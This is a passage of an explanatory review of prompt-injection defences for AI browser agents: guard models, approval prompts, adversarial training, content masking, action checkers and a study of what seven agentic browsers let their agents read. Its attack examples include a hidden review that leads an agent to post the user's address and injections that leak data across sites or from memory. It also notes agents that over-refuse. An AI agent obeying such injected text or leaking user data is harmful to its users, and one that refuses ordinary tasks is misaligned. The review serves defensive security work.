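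How often the guard interrupts also matters. WebAgentGuard 8B would interrupt about one harmless step in eight, often enough for the evidence on fatigue to apply directly. WARD 0.8B would interrupt about one in 385. People may read such rare prompts more carefully. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, and plans come up less often than single commands. But someone who has dismissed 26 false alarms has good reason to dismiss the next one. These studies did not test alarms that are both rare and nearly always false, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

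Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to the incident in 80 of them. It notes that some users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns that commercial agents' reliance on user approval makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions. It adds that the only alternative is often an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

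The content of the prompt matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a bare request to allow an action leaves the user guessing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. On the laptop-bag page, a prompt about typing into a question box would not mention the review that caused the typing, but a guard's prompt could, because the guard has examined the page.

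Developers might try to reduce approval prompts by having the system learn from a user's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to finish work, so a system that learned from them could turn a bad habit into a permanent rule.

#### Ask, stop or try another way

If a guard catches every attack and the software asks the user each time whether to continue, some attacks will still succeed because users approve them. Of the attacks that have already fooled the agent, 86% go ahead if users refuse as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, and 40% if they refuse as often as Yan's more cautious participants. Software that ended the task without asking would stop all of these attacks, but if one page in 10,000 were malicious, it would also interrupt up to 26 harmless tasks for every attack it stopped.

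The time spent answering is small by comparison. Yan's participants took 142 seconds over 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, so answering 26 false alarms would take less than four minutes if the user is at the computer. But part of an agent's appeal is that the user can leave it to work, and a prompt that nobody sees can hold up a task for hours.

A third option is to block the action and let the agent continue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that refuses an action and gives a reason, after which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The software turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry. This is harder to do with a guard that judges pages, because an agent can choose a different command but can't buy the bag without the shop's checkout page.

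### When does a parallel guard add waiting time?

The agent and the guard work at the same time, so the guard delays a step only if it finishes last:

extra wait = max(0, guard's time − agent's time).

Chen and colleagues timed WebAgentGuard at 2.15 seconds per page for the 4B version and 3.24 seconds for the 8B version. The agents in their comparison took 5.43 to 7.74 seconds to produce an action, so on average the guard finished first. If the 8B guard had run before the agent instead of alongside it, it would have lengthened the fastest agent's step by 60%.

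Cao and colleagues' timings support a different conclusion about the same guard. The table shows seconds per step for agents built on the WebArena framework in one test and on Browser-Use in the other.

| Model | WebArena | VPI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.99 | 7.35 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 4.84 | 6.03 |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | not tested | 5.43 |
| Agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 3.64 | not tested |
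| WARD 0.8B | 2.24 | 2.37 |
| WARD 2B | 2.37 | 2.45 |
| WebAgentGuard 4B | 8.81 | 9.65 |
| WebAgentGuard 8B | 10.03 | 9.63 |

WARD finished before every agent, but WebAgentGuard finished before only the slow Claude agent on WebArena. With the GPT-4o agent on WebArena, the 8B version of WebAgentGuard would add 5.19 seconds to each step, or about 52 seconds to a ten-step task.

The two papers' timings for WebAgentGuard differ by a factor of three to four, although both teams used a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. The agents' Browser-Use times are identical in both papers, so only the guard's timing changed. The most likely cause is software, since Chen and colleagues ran their guard on vLLM, a program designed to run language models quickly. In Cao and colleagues' test, WARD 0.8B generated about 59 tokens per second and WebAgentGuard 8B about 42, a small difference for models that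 differ tenfold in size, which suggests that a fixed overhead slowed both. If so, WARD was faster in this test mainly because it generated about a third as many tokens, and faster software might bring WebAgentGuard's time back below the agents' times.

Faster agents leave a guard less time to finish its check before they choose an action. WARD 0.8B finished 1.4 seconds before the Gemini 3 Flash agent, the fastest agent in the test. An agent that chose its action in 1.5 seconds would have to wait another 0.74 seconds for the same guard, making each step about 50% longer. Agents are likely to get faster, and guards would have to get faster too to avoid delaying them.

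Average times also hide some delays. Suppose an agent always takes 3.64 seconds, and its guard takes two seconds on nine pages and five seconds on a long tenth page. The guard's average is 2.3 seconds, less than the agent's, but the guard still delays the tenth step by 1.36 seconds. The test conditions also favoured the guards, because each had a powerful processor to itself and handled one page at a time, whereas the agents' models ran on companies' remote servers. A guard on a busy shared server would have to queue, and one on an ordinary laptop would run more slowly.

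### The extra computation

Running the guard in parallel hides its delay, but you still pay for a second model to read every page. At Cao and colleagues' speeds, checking 1,000 steps one at a time occupies an H200 for 37 minutes with WARD 0.8B and 2.8 hours with WebAgentGuard 8B. At Chen and colleagues' speed, WebAgentGuard 8B takes 54 minutes. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the 1,000 checks cost about $1.90 with WARD and between $2.70 and $8.40 with WebAgentGuard.

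An operator could lower these costs by checking several pages at once, or by reusing a verdict when neither the page nor the task has changed. The small text detector from *BrowseSafe++* costs only about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, but it doesn't write an analysis or look at the screenshot.

A guard can also save tokens by writing an analysis only when a quick check raises a suspicion, as Anthropic's coding agent does. The first check answers with a single token and errs towards blocking, and a second check reasons only about the actions the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. A web guard built this way could clear most pages with one token instead of the 130 or more that WARD writes. However, the second check also released some actions that the first had rightly stopped. On a small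 set of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised, adding the second check raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

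## What else protects the agent, and what do browser makers use?

A guard can stop only the attacks it detects, and even WARD missed a few when an attacker could keep revising the text. Developers can also train the agent to resist injected instructions, hide untrusted text from it, or check each action before the browser carries it out. Browser makers combine several of these measures and also limit which sites an agent can read.

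### Training the agent to resist

Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training (DMAST) trains an agent by having it play against an attacker. Liu and colleagues designed it after finding that altered screenshots got private data out of an agent more often than altered text did. One model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, plays both agent and attacker, with a different system prompt for each. At each step, the attacker sees the clean page and the user's task, then changes the page's code, which alters both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The attacker never sees the private data it is trying to obtain, such as a made-up password.

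Every run ends in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data revealed | −1 | +1 |

Because of the middle row, the agent can't score well by refusing to act. Both sides lose when the task fails and the data stays safe, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, although Liu and colleagues call it that.

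Training has three stages.

1. In imitation learning, a larger model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, plays both sides, and the small model learns from its successful runs. Some of these runs contain no attack, so that the small model does not become too defensive.
2. In oracle-guided fine-tuning, the researchers take steps from successful runs on clean pages and add an attack to each page. Another model, the oracle, sees both versions of the page and writes new reasoning that leads to the original action without mentioning the attack. The small model then learns to produce that reasoning and action from the attacked page.
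3. In self-play, the small model plays agent and attacker against each other and learns from the rewards through GRPO. The researchers keep only tasks on which both sides sometimes succeed, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical results.

In the second stage, the DMAST agent learns to carry on as if the attack were not there, whereas a guard such as WARD learns to describe the attack and report it. On the laptop-bag page, the DMAST agent would compare prices and report the cheapest bag without mentioning the review. The user would get no warning, and the browser maker would get no alert from which to learn about new attacks.

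Liu and colleagues tested the result on 28 unseen types of MiniWob++ task and on 100 tasks adapted from VisualWebArena, a benchmark with more realistic sites. The 27B model was the attacker in every test, and an attack succeeded if the agent revealed private data.

| Agent | MiniWob++: attacks succeed | MiniWob++: tasks completed safely | VisualWebArena: attacks succeed | VisualWebArena: tasks completed safely |
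|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Untrained, with a security prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| After stage 1 | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After stage 2 | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After stage 3 | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| After stage 3, with a security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training roughly halved the attack success rate on both benchmarks, mostly through self-play, but a security prompt alone lowered it further than all three training stages did. Liu and colleagues argue that the prompt causes "refusal collapse", where the agent avoids acting at all. Their evidence is weak. On VisualWebArena, the percentages fit three completed tasks instead of six, and on MiniWob++ the agent completed slightly more tasks with the prompt than without it.

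Training has a clearer benefit when developers combine it with the prompt. On MiniWob++, an agent with both completed 25.0% of tasks, compared with 15.3% with the prompt alone, and fewer attacks succeeded. On VisualWebArena, the two setups differed by about one successful attack. The prompt had a strong effect here, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, a warning in the system prompt did little to protect a Browser-Use agent. How much a warning helps evidently depends on its wording, the model and the attack.

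According to its abstract, DMAST doubles task completion on unfamiliar tasks, but the rise on VisualWebArena was from about six tasks to ten, which could easily be chance. The oracle stage may also matter less than its place in the design suggests. When the researchers skipped it, the finished agent completed 23.8% of MiniWob++ tasks instead of 25.7%, and the attack success rate was 11.2% instead of 10.8%, both differences within the noise.

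#### An attacker with a history

ARLAS, an earlier project with some of the same researchers, trains two separate models as agent and attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, point out that an agent trained only against the newest attacker may forget how to resist older attacks. The attacker could then return to an old method, and the two would repeat the same attacks and defences. ARLAS therefore trains the agent against attackers picked at random from all earlier versions. The attacker always trains against the newest agent, so it has to find new attacks.

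The agents read a text outline of each page, without a screenshot. On unseen web tasks, the ARLAS agent leaked private data less often than agents trained with other methods, against every attacker it faced. The researchers then tested it on AgentDojo, which was not used in training.

| Model and training | Attacks succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B, untrained | 6.3% | 24.4% |
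| Gemma3 12B, ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemma3 12B, newest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemma3 12B, tasks without attacks | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, ARLAS | 1.4% | 31.2% |

These gains are small. SPAG, an existing self-play method that the team adapted, matched ARLAS on Gemma, with 5.4% of attacks succeeding and 26.2% of tasks completed. Resistance learned on web pages carried over only weakly to other tools. The untrained models also left little room for improvement, and some of their apparent safety may reflect low ability, since they completed less than a third of the users' tasks.

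#### Instead of a guard, or behind one?

A trained agent needs no second model, so it adds no delay or cost at each step. It also has access to its earlier actions and its planned next action, which a page guard does not. *AdvEvo-MARL*, a proposal for training groups of cooperating agents, describes an external guard as a single point of failure because an attacker who compromises the guard makes the whole system unsafe. That objection is strongest if the agents behind the guard have no resistance of their own.

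An agent protected only by training still reads hostile text while it has access to its tools, so any failure can lead directly to an action. Developers who rent a closed model usually can't retrain it this way, but they can attach a guard to it. Each new agent model also needs its own training, while the same guard can stay in place.

A guard can be combined with the DMAST agent. If the guard missed 5% of attacks and the two failed independently, the attack success rate would fall from the agent's 21.4% to about 1.1%, though they may well fail on the same pages.

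### Hiding strangers' text

The method in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (UCM) removes strangers' text before the agent reads the page. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues observe that a page's code usually shows which parts hold reviews, comments or advertisements, whatever those parts contain. A script in the browser replaces each part with a labelled placeholder, such as "review 3". The screenshot shows the same placeholders, which also hide any text in customers' photographs.

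Many tasks do not need the masked text. On the laptop-bag page, the agent can still see the shop's own product name, price and buttons, which is enough to find the cheapest bag. If the user also asks whether customers complain about the zip, the agent has to consult a quarantined model, a separate model that reads masked content on its behalf:

1. The agent names one masked element, asks a question about it and chooses the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list.
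2. The quarantined model reads the element and writes brief reasoning and an answer.
3. The software discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has the requested type.

The malicious review can make the quarantined model give a false "yes" about the zip. It can't send the agent an instruction to post an address, because the agent receives only the "yes". The agent also has to write any list of options itself, with a maximum of ten, and can ask at most five questions about each element. These limits make it hard to reconstruct free text piece by piece.

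#### What is guaranteed

Nikolić and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that anyone whose text enters a language model's input can control everything the model writes. An attacker may therefore fully control the quarantined model. Even then, UCM guarantees that the attacker's instructions cannot reach the agent and give it a new task. The researchers call this guarantee control-flow security.

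The guarantee holds only if the site's owner is honest, every element with untrusted content has the right label, and the site has no flaw that lets a stranger's text escape from its element. A fraudulent shop fails the first condition, so the researchers suggest using UCM on a list of trusted sites and detection elsewhere.

The guarantee does not cover false information. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for harm that an attacker with full control of the quarantined model could do on GitLab. Most of what it found would only disrupt the user's task. The two outcomes that affected security were that the agent could work on the wrong project or give the wrong person access to a project. Both would require the attacker to anticipate what the user was going to ask.

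Opinions pooled from many reviews are harder to distort because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call. An instruction in one review cannot change how the model reads the others, so an attacker would need to control a large share of the reviews.

#### Tasks that no longer work

The team built ten websites, including a bank, a shop and a forum, and wrote 100 tasks for them. Half of the tasks needed masked content. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the agent and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

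Since the same team designed the sites and the tasks, a test on GitLab is more informative. It used 41 kinds of task from WebArena. Models declared four of them impossible with masking:

- changing a project website's title in its code;
- finding the email address of a branch's most active contributor;
- naming a project's most active contributor;
- listing its top three contributors.

All four need free text from a masked element, and the quarantined model can't return free text. A request to summarise the laptop bag's reviews would fail for the same reason. The problem is wider on marketplaces, where outside sellers write many of the product descriptions. If the shop can't vouch for those either, placeholders will hide much of the information a shopper needs.

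UCM has a fallback for such tasks. If the agent declares a task impossible, the quarantined model may return text, but only after the user approves it. With this fallback, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking. The protection then depends on the user's judgment, and the studies of approval prompts in the previous section give little reason to rely on it. This prompt does at least show the agent's question, the original text and the proposed answer, so the user can check the answer before approving it.

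#### One wrong label

The researchers also tested UCM against GitLab attacks that used 12 of WASP's goals. They strengthened the attacks and changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the attacked text. Attacks on a Claude Sonnet 4 agent succeeded in 17% of cases without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with UCM.

The test used so few attacks that 17% is only about two goals out of 12, so it gives little evidence of how much UCM improves on a warning. UCM's design is stronger support for the 0%, provided its conditions hold. When the researchers deliberately left the attacked element unmasked, the attack success rate rose to 6%, about the same as with the warning.

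Correct labels are therefore very important, and someone has to produce them. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took 15 to 30 rules per site. About 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so labelling a fairly small number of sites could cover much of what people do online. OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels that help its Atlas browser, and site owners could add trust labels in the same way.

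For sites without labels, a language model can infer them from the page's code with all the text removed, so that no stranger's words can influence it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7% of the groups on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, as calculated from the published shares. A single missed group voids the guarantee for pages that contain it, so automatic labels make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

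### Checking the action

Text on a page does no harm until the agent acts on it, so a checker can examine the agent's actions instead of the text. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites by their consequences. Safe actions, such as typing a review without submitting it, have no lasting effect. Low-risk actions, such as adding an item to a cart, have minor, reversible effects. High-risk actions, such as sending an email or posting a public review, may be irreversible or affect other people.

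The checker is a function f(S, A, R) → {safe, low, high}, where S is the state of the page, A is the proposed action and R is the set of risk definitions. In the laptop-bag case, the checker would rate typing the address into the question box as safe and pressing the button to publish it as high-risk. The software would then pause the agent and ask the user before the address became public.

Training on these labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it recognised from 20% to 76%. It gave the rest of the high-risk actions a milder label. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for actions involving money or legal commitments. General models available at the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 60% on both measures, but newer ones may do better.

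The function does not take the user's instruction as input, so it gives the same label to a purchase the user requested and one an attacker requested. The user has to tell them apart, and frequent shoppers would have to do this often even if nobody attacked them. The checker also reads the page, so an attacker could write text aimed at it, as with any guard. The published tests measure how well it predicts the consequences of ordinary actions and do not include prompt injection.

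*ShieldAgent* (2025) checks an agent's actions against written safety policies. It turns the relevant rules into simple statements, retrieves examples of how it verified similar cases, and plans a series of steps that use tools to check whether each statement is true. For a rule against publishing personal data, it might check whether the text contains an address and whether other people can see the text box. It also stores the recent interaction history so it can consider what led up to an action. This kind of check is easier to audit than a single risk label, but it works only if someone has written a rule that covers the case.

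#### A checker that never reads the page

Google has built a checker for Chrome that receives only metadata about the agent's proposed action, not the page. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it on behalf of the browser's security team. A planner model reads the page and proposes an action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, uses the metadata to decide whether the action serves the user's goal. If the critic rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

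An attacker cannot use the page to give the critic instructions, because the critic does not see the page. In the laptop-bag case, it would compare the user's request to find the cheapest bag with the agent's proposal to post text in a public question box. The two do not match, however persuasive the review is.

Because the critic is isolated from the page, it can block a legitimate action. Suppose the shop shows delivery prices only after the customer enters a postcode. The agent has a good reason to enter one, but that reason is on the page, and the critic's input may show only personal data going into a form. The critic can also approve a harmful action that looks like part of the task. If the user asks the agent to put a question to the seller, posting in the question box fits the task. The critic could then catch the leaked address only if the metadata includes the text of the post.

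Including that text would weaken the isolation, because the planner writes it after reading the page, and some of an attacker's words could reach the critic inside the proposed action. Parker says that the critic sees no "unfiltered" web content and that the web cannot poison it "directly", which does not rule out indirect influence.

False information remains a problem here too. If fake reviews lead the agent to recommend the wrong bag, it is still making a recommendation, as the user asked.

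Google Cloud tells its customers that the critic vetoes an action instantly if an injection tries to hijack the agent. Parker describes the critic more cautiously, as one layer among several, and does not report how often it misses an attack or rejects a legitimate action.

### The other layers in Chrome

Chrome also has a page guard similar to WebAgentGuard and WARD. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. It runs in parallel with the planner and can block actions based on content it judges to be an attack. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

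A third layer limits the agent to certain origins, which are roughly the website addresses a browser uses to tell sites apart. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A gating function that does not see web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent does not receive embedded frames, such as most advertisements, from origins outside these sets. Chrome also limits model-generated addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker.

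The last layer of protection is asking the user. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. The agent is also supposed to ask before it makes a purchase, sends a message or takes another consequential action. This second kind of confirmation can fail because a model has to recognise that an action is consequential, whereas a fixed list determines which sites are sensitive.

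These layers would apply to the laptop-bag review as follows.

| Layer | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Page classifier | Blocks the action if it recognises the review as an attack |
| User Alignment Critic | Rejects the post if it sees that posting does not help to compare prices |
| Limits on origins | None, because the review and the question box belong to the same shop |
| User confirmation | Stops the post if the agent asks and the user refuses |

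Only the limits on origins work without anyone recognising that something is wrong. They help when an attack on one site aims at data from another, but they do not help in this case.

Google tests the whole system with automated attacks on sandboxed sites. Security researchers write the initial examples, and language models generate variations. Google prioritizes attacks delivered through social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing passwords. Its engineers use the attack success rate to guide their work, but Parker's post doesn't include the rate, so outsiders can't tell from the post how much each layer contributes. Google also pays up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of these boundaries.

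### What seven browsers let their agents read

Browsers have separated websites from each other since 1995 through the same-origin policy. A malicious site cannot read a bank's page that is open in another tab or embedded in a frame on its own page. An agent that reads both sites and can type into either can carry information across that boundary.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far seven browsers with built-in agents allow this. The two University of Washington researchers built harmless test pages and prompted each agent manually in January and February 2026, asking, for example, whether it could read embedded frames, other tabs and hidden elements. They assumed that some prompt injections succeed and did not measure how often.

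| Browser and agent | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads hidden elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission | no |
| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory | yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no | yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission | no |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission | yes |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes | no |
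| Firefox AI Mode | no | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no | no |

Four products gave the agent the contents of frames from other sites: Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. On Atlas, the researchers demonstrated a complete attack in which one site obtained content from another through the agent. On the other three, they found only the preconditions for this attack, so an attacker would still need a working injection.

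Every agent in the study could read parts of a page outside the visible area, and Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read hidden elements. A guard for these agents therefore needs to inspect more than a screenshot of the visible area.

Chrome's result seems to conflict with Parker's account from two months earlier, which says the agent does not see frames from unrelated origins. Parker also says Chrome had started with a simpler version that tracks only the origins where the agent may both read and act. That may explain the difference, or the limits may not have applied to the feature the researchers tested. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, and whether a malicious page could influence the decision.

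#### Is access a flaw in itself?

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in these browsers the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. A model's mistake can now break a protection that used to hold regardless of what a page contained.

Their argument is the stronger one if injections cannot be ruled out, which OpenAI has conceded. Suppose a malicious advertisement appears beside the user's email, and its injection works on one visit in 1,000. An agent that can read both may leak messages on that visit. Better detection would make such leaks rarer, but withholding the advertisement's frame from the agent prevents them even when detection fails, because the agent never receives the instructions.

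The security company Trail of Bits reaches a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). Its main recommendation to developers is to extend the same-origin policy to AI agents.

Limits on access also take away useful functions. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in the study and the least capable. Its agent receives only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, so it can't compare prices across tabs or fill in a form. Anthropic sets a narrower limit by blocking its extension, Claude for Chrome, from some sensitive sites, such as banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner still single it out for caution, because as an extension it can run its own code inside web pages.

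The study describes browsers as they were in early 2026, and their makers update them often. Microsoft helped fund the work through gifts, and its Edge browser was among the safer ones in the tests, but the test pages are public, so others can repeat the tests. In a University of Washington summary, Kohlbrenner said that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

The researchers found that the agents' memory was another route between sites. Some agents mixed information from different sites when they summarized what they had read, and the record of where it came from could change or disappear. An agent might refuse an instruction on the page where it first appears but follow it later when retrieving it from memory. A guard that checks only the current page would then miss it.
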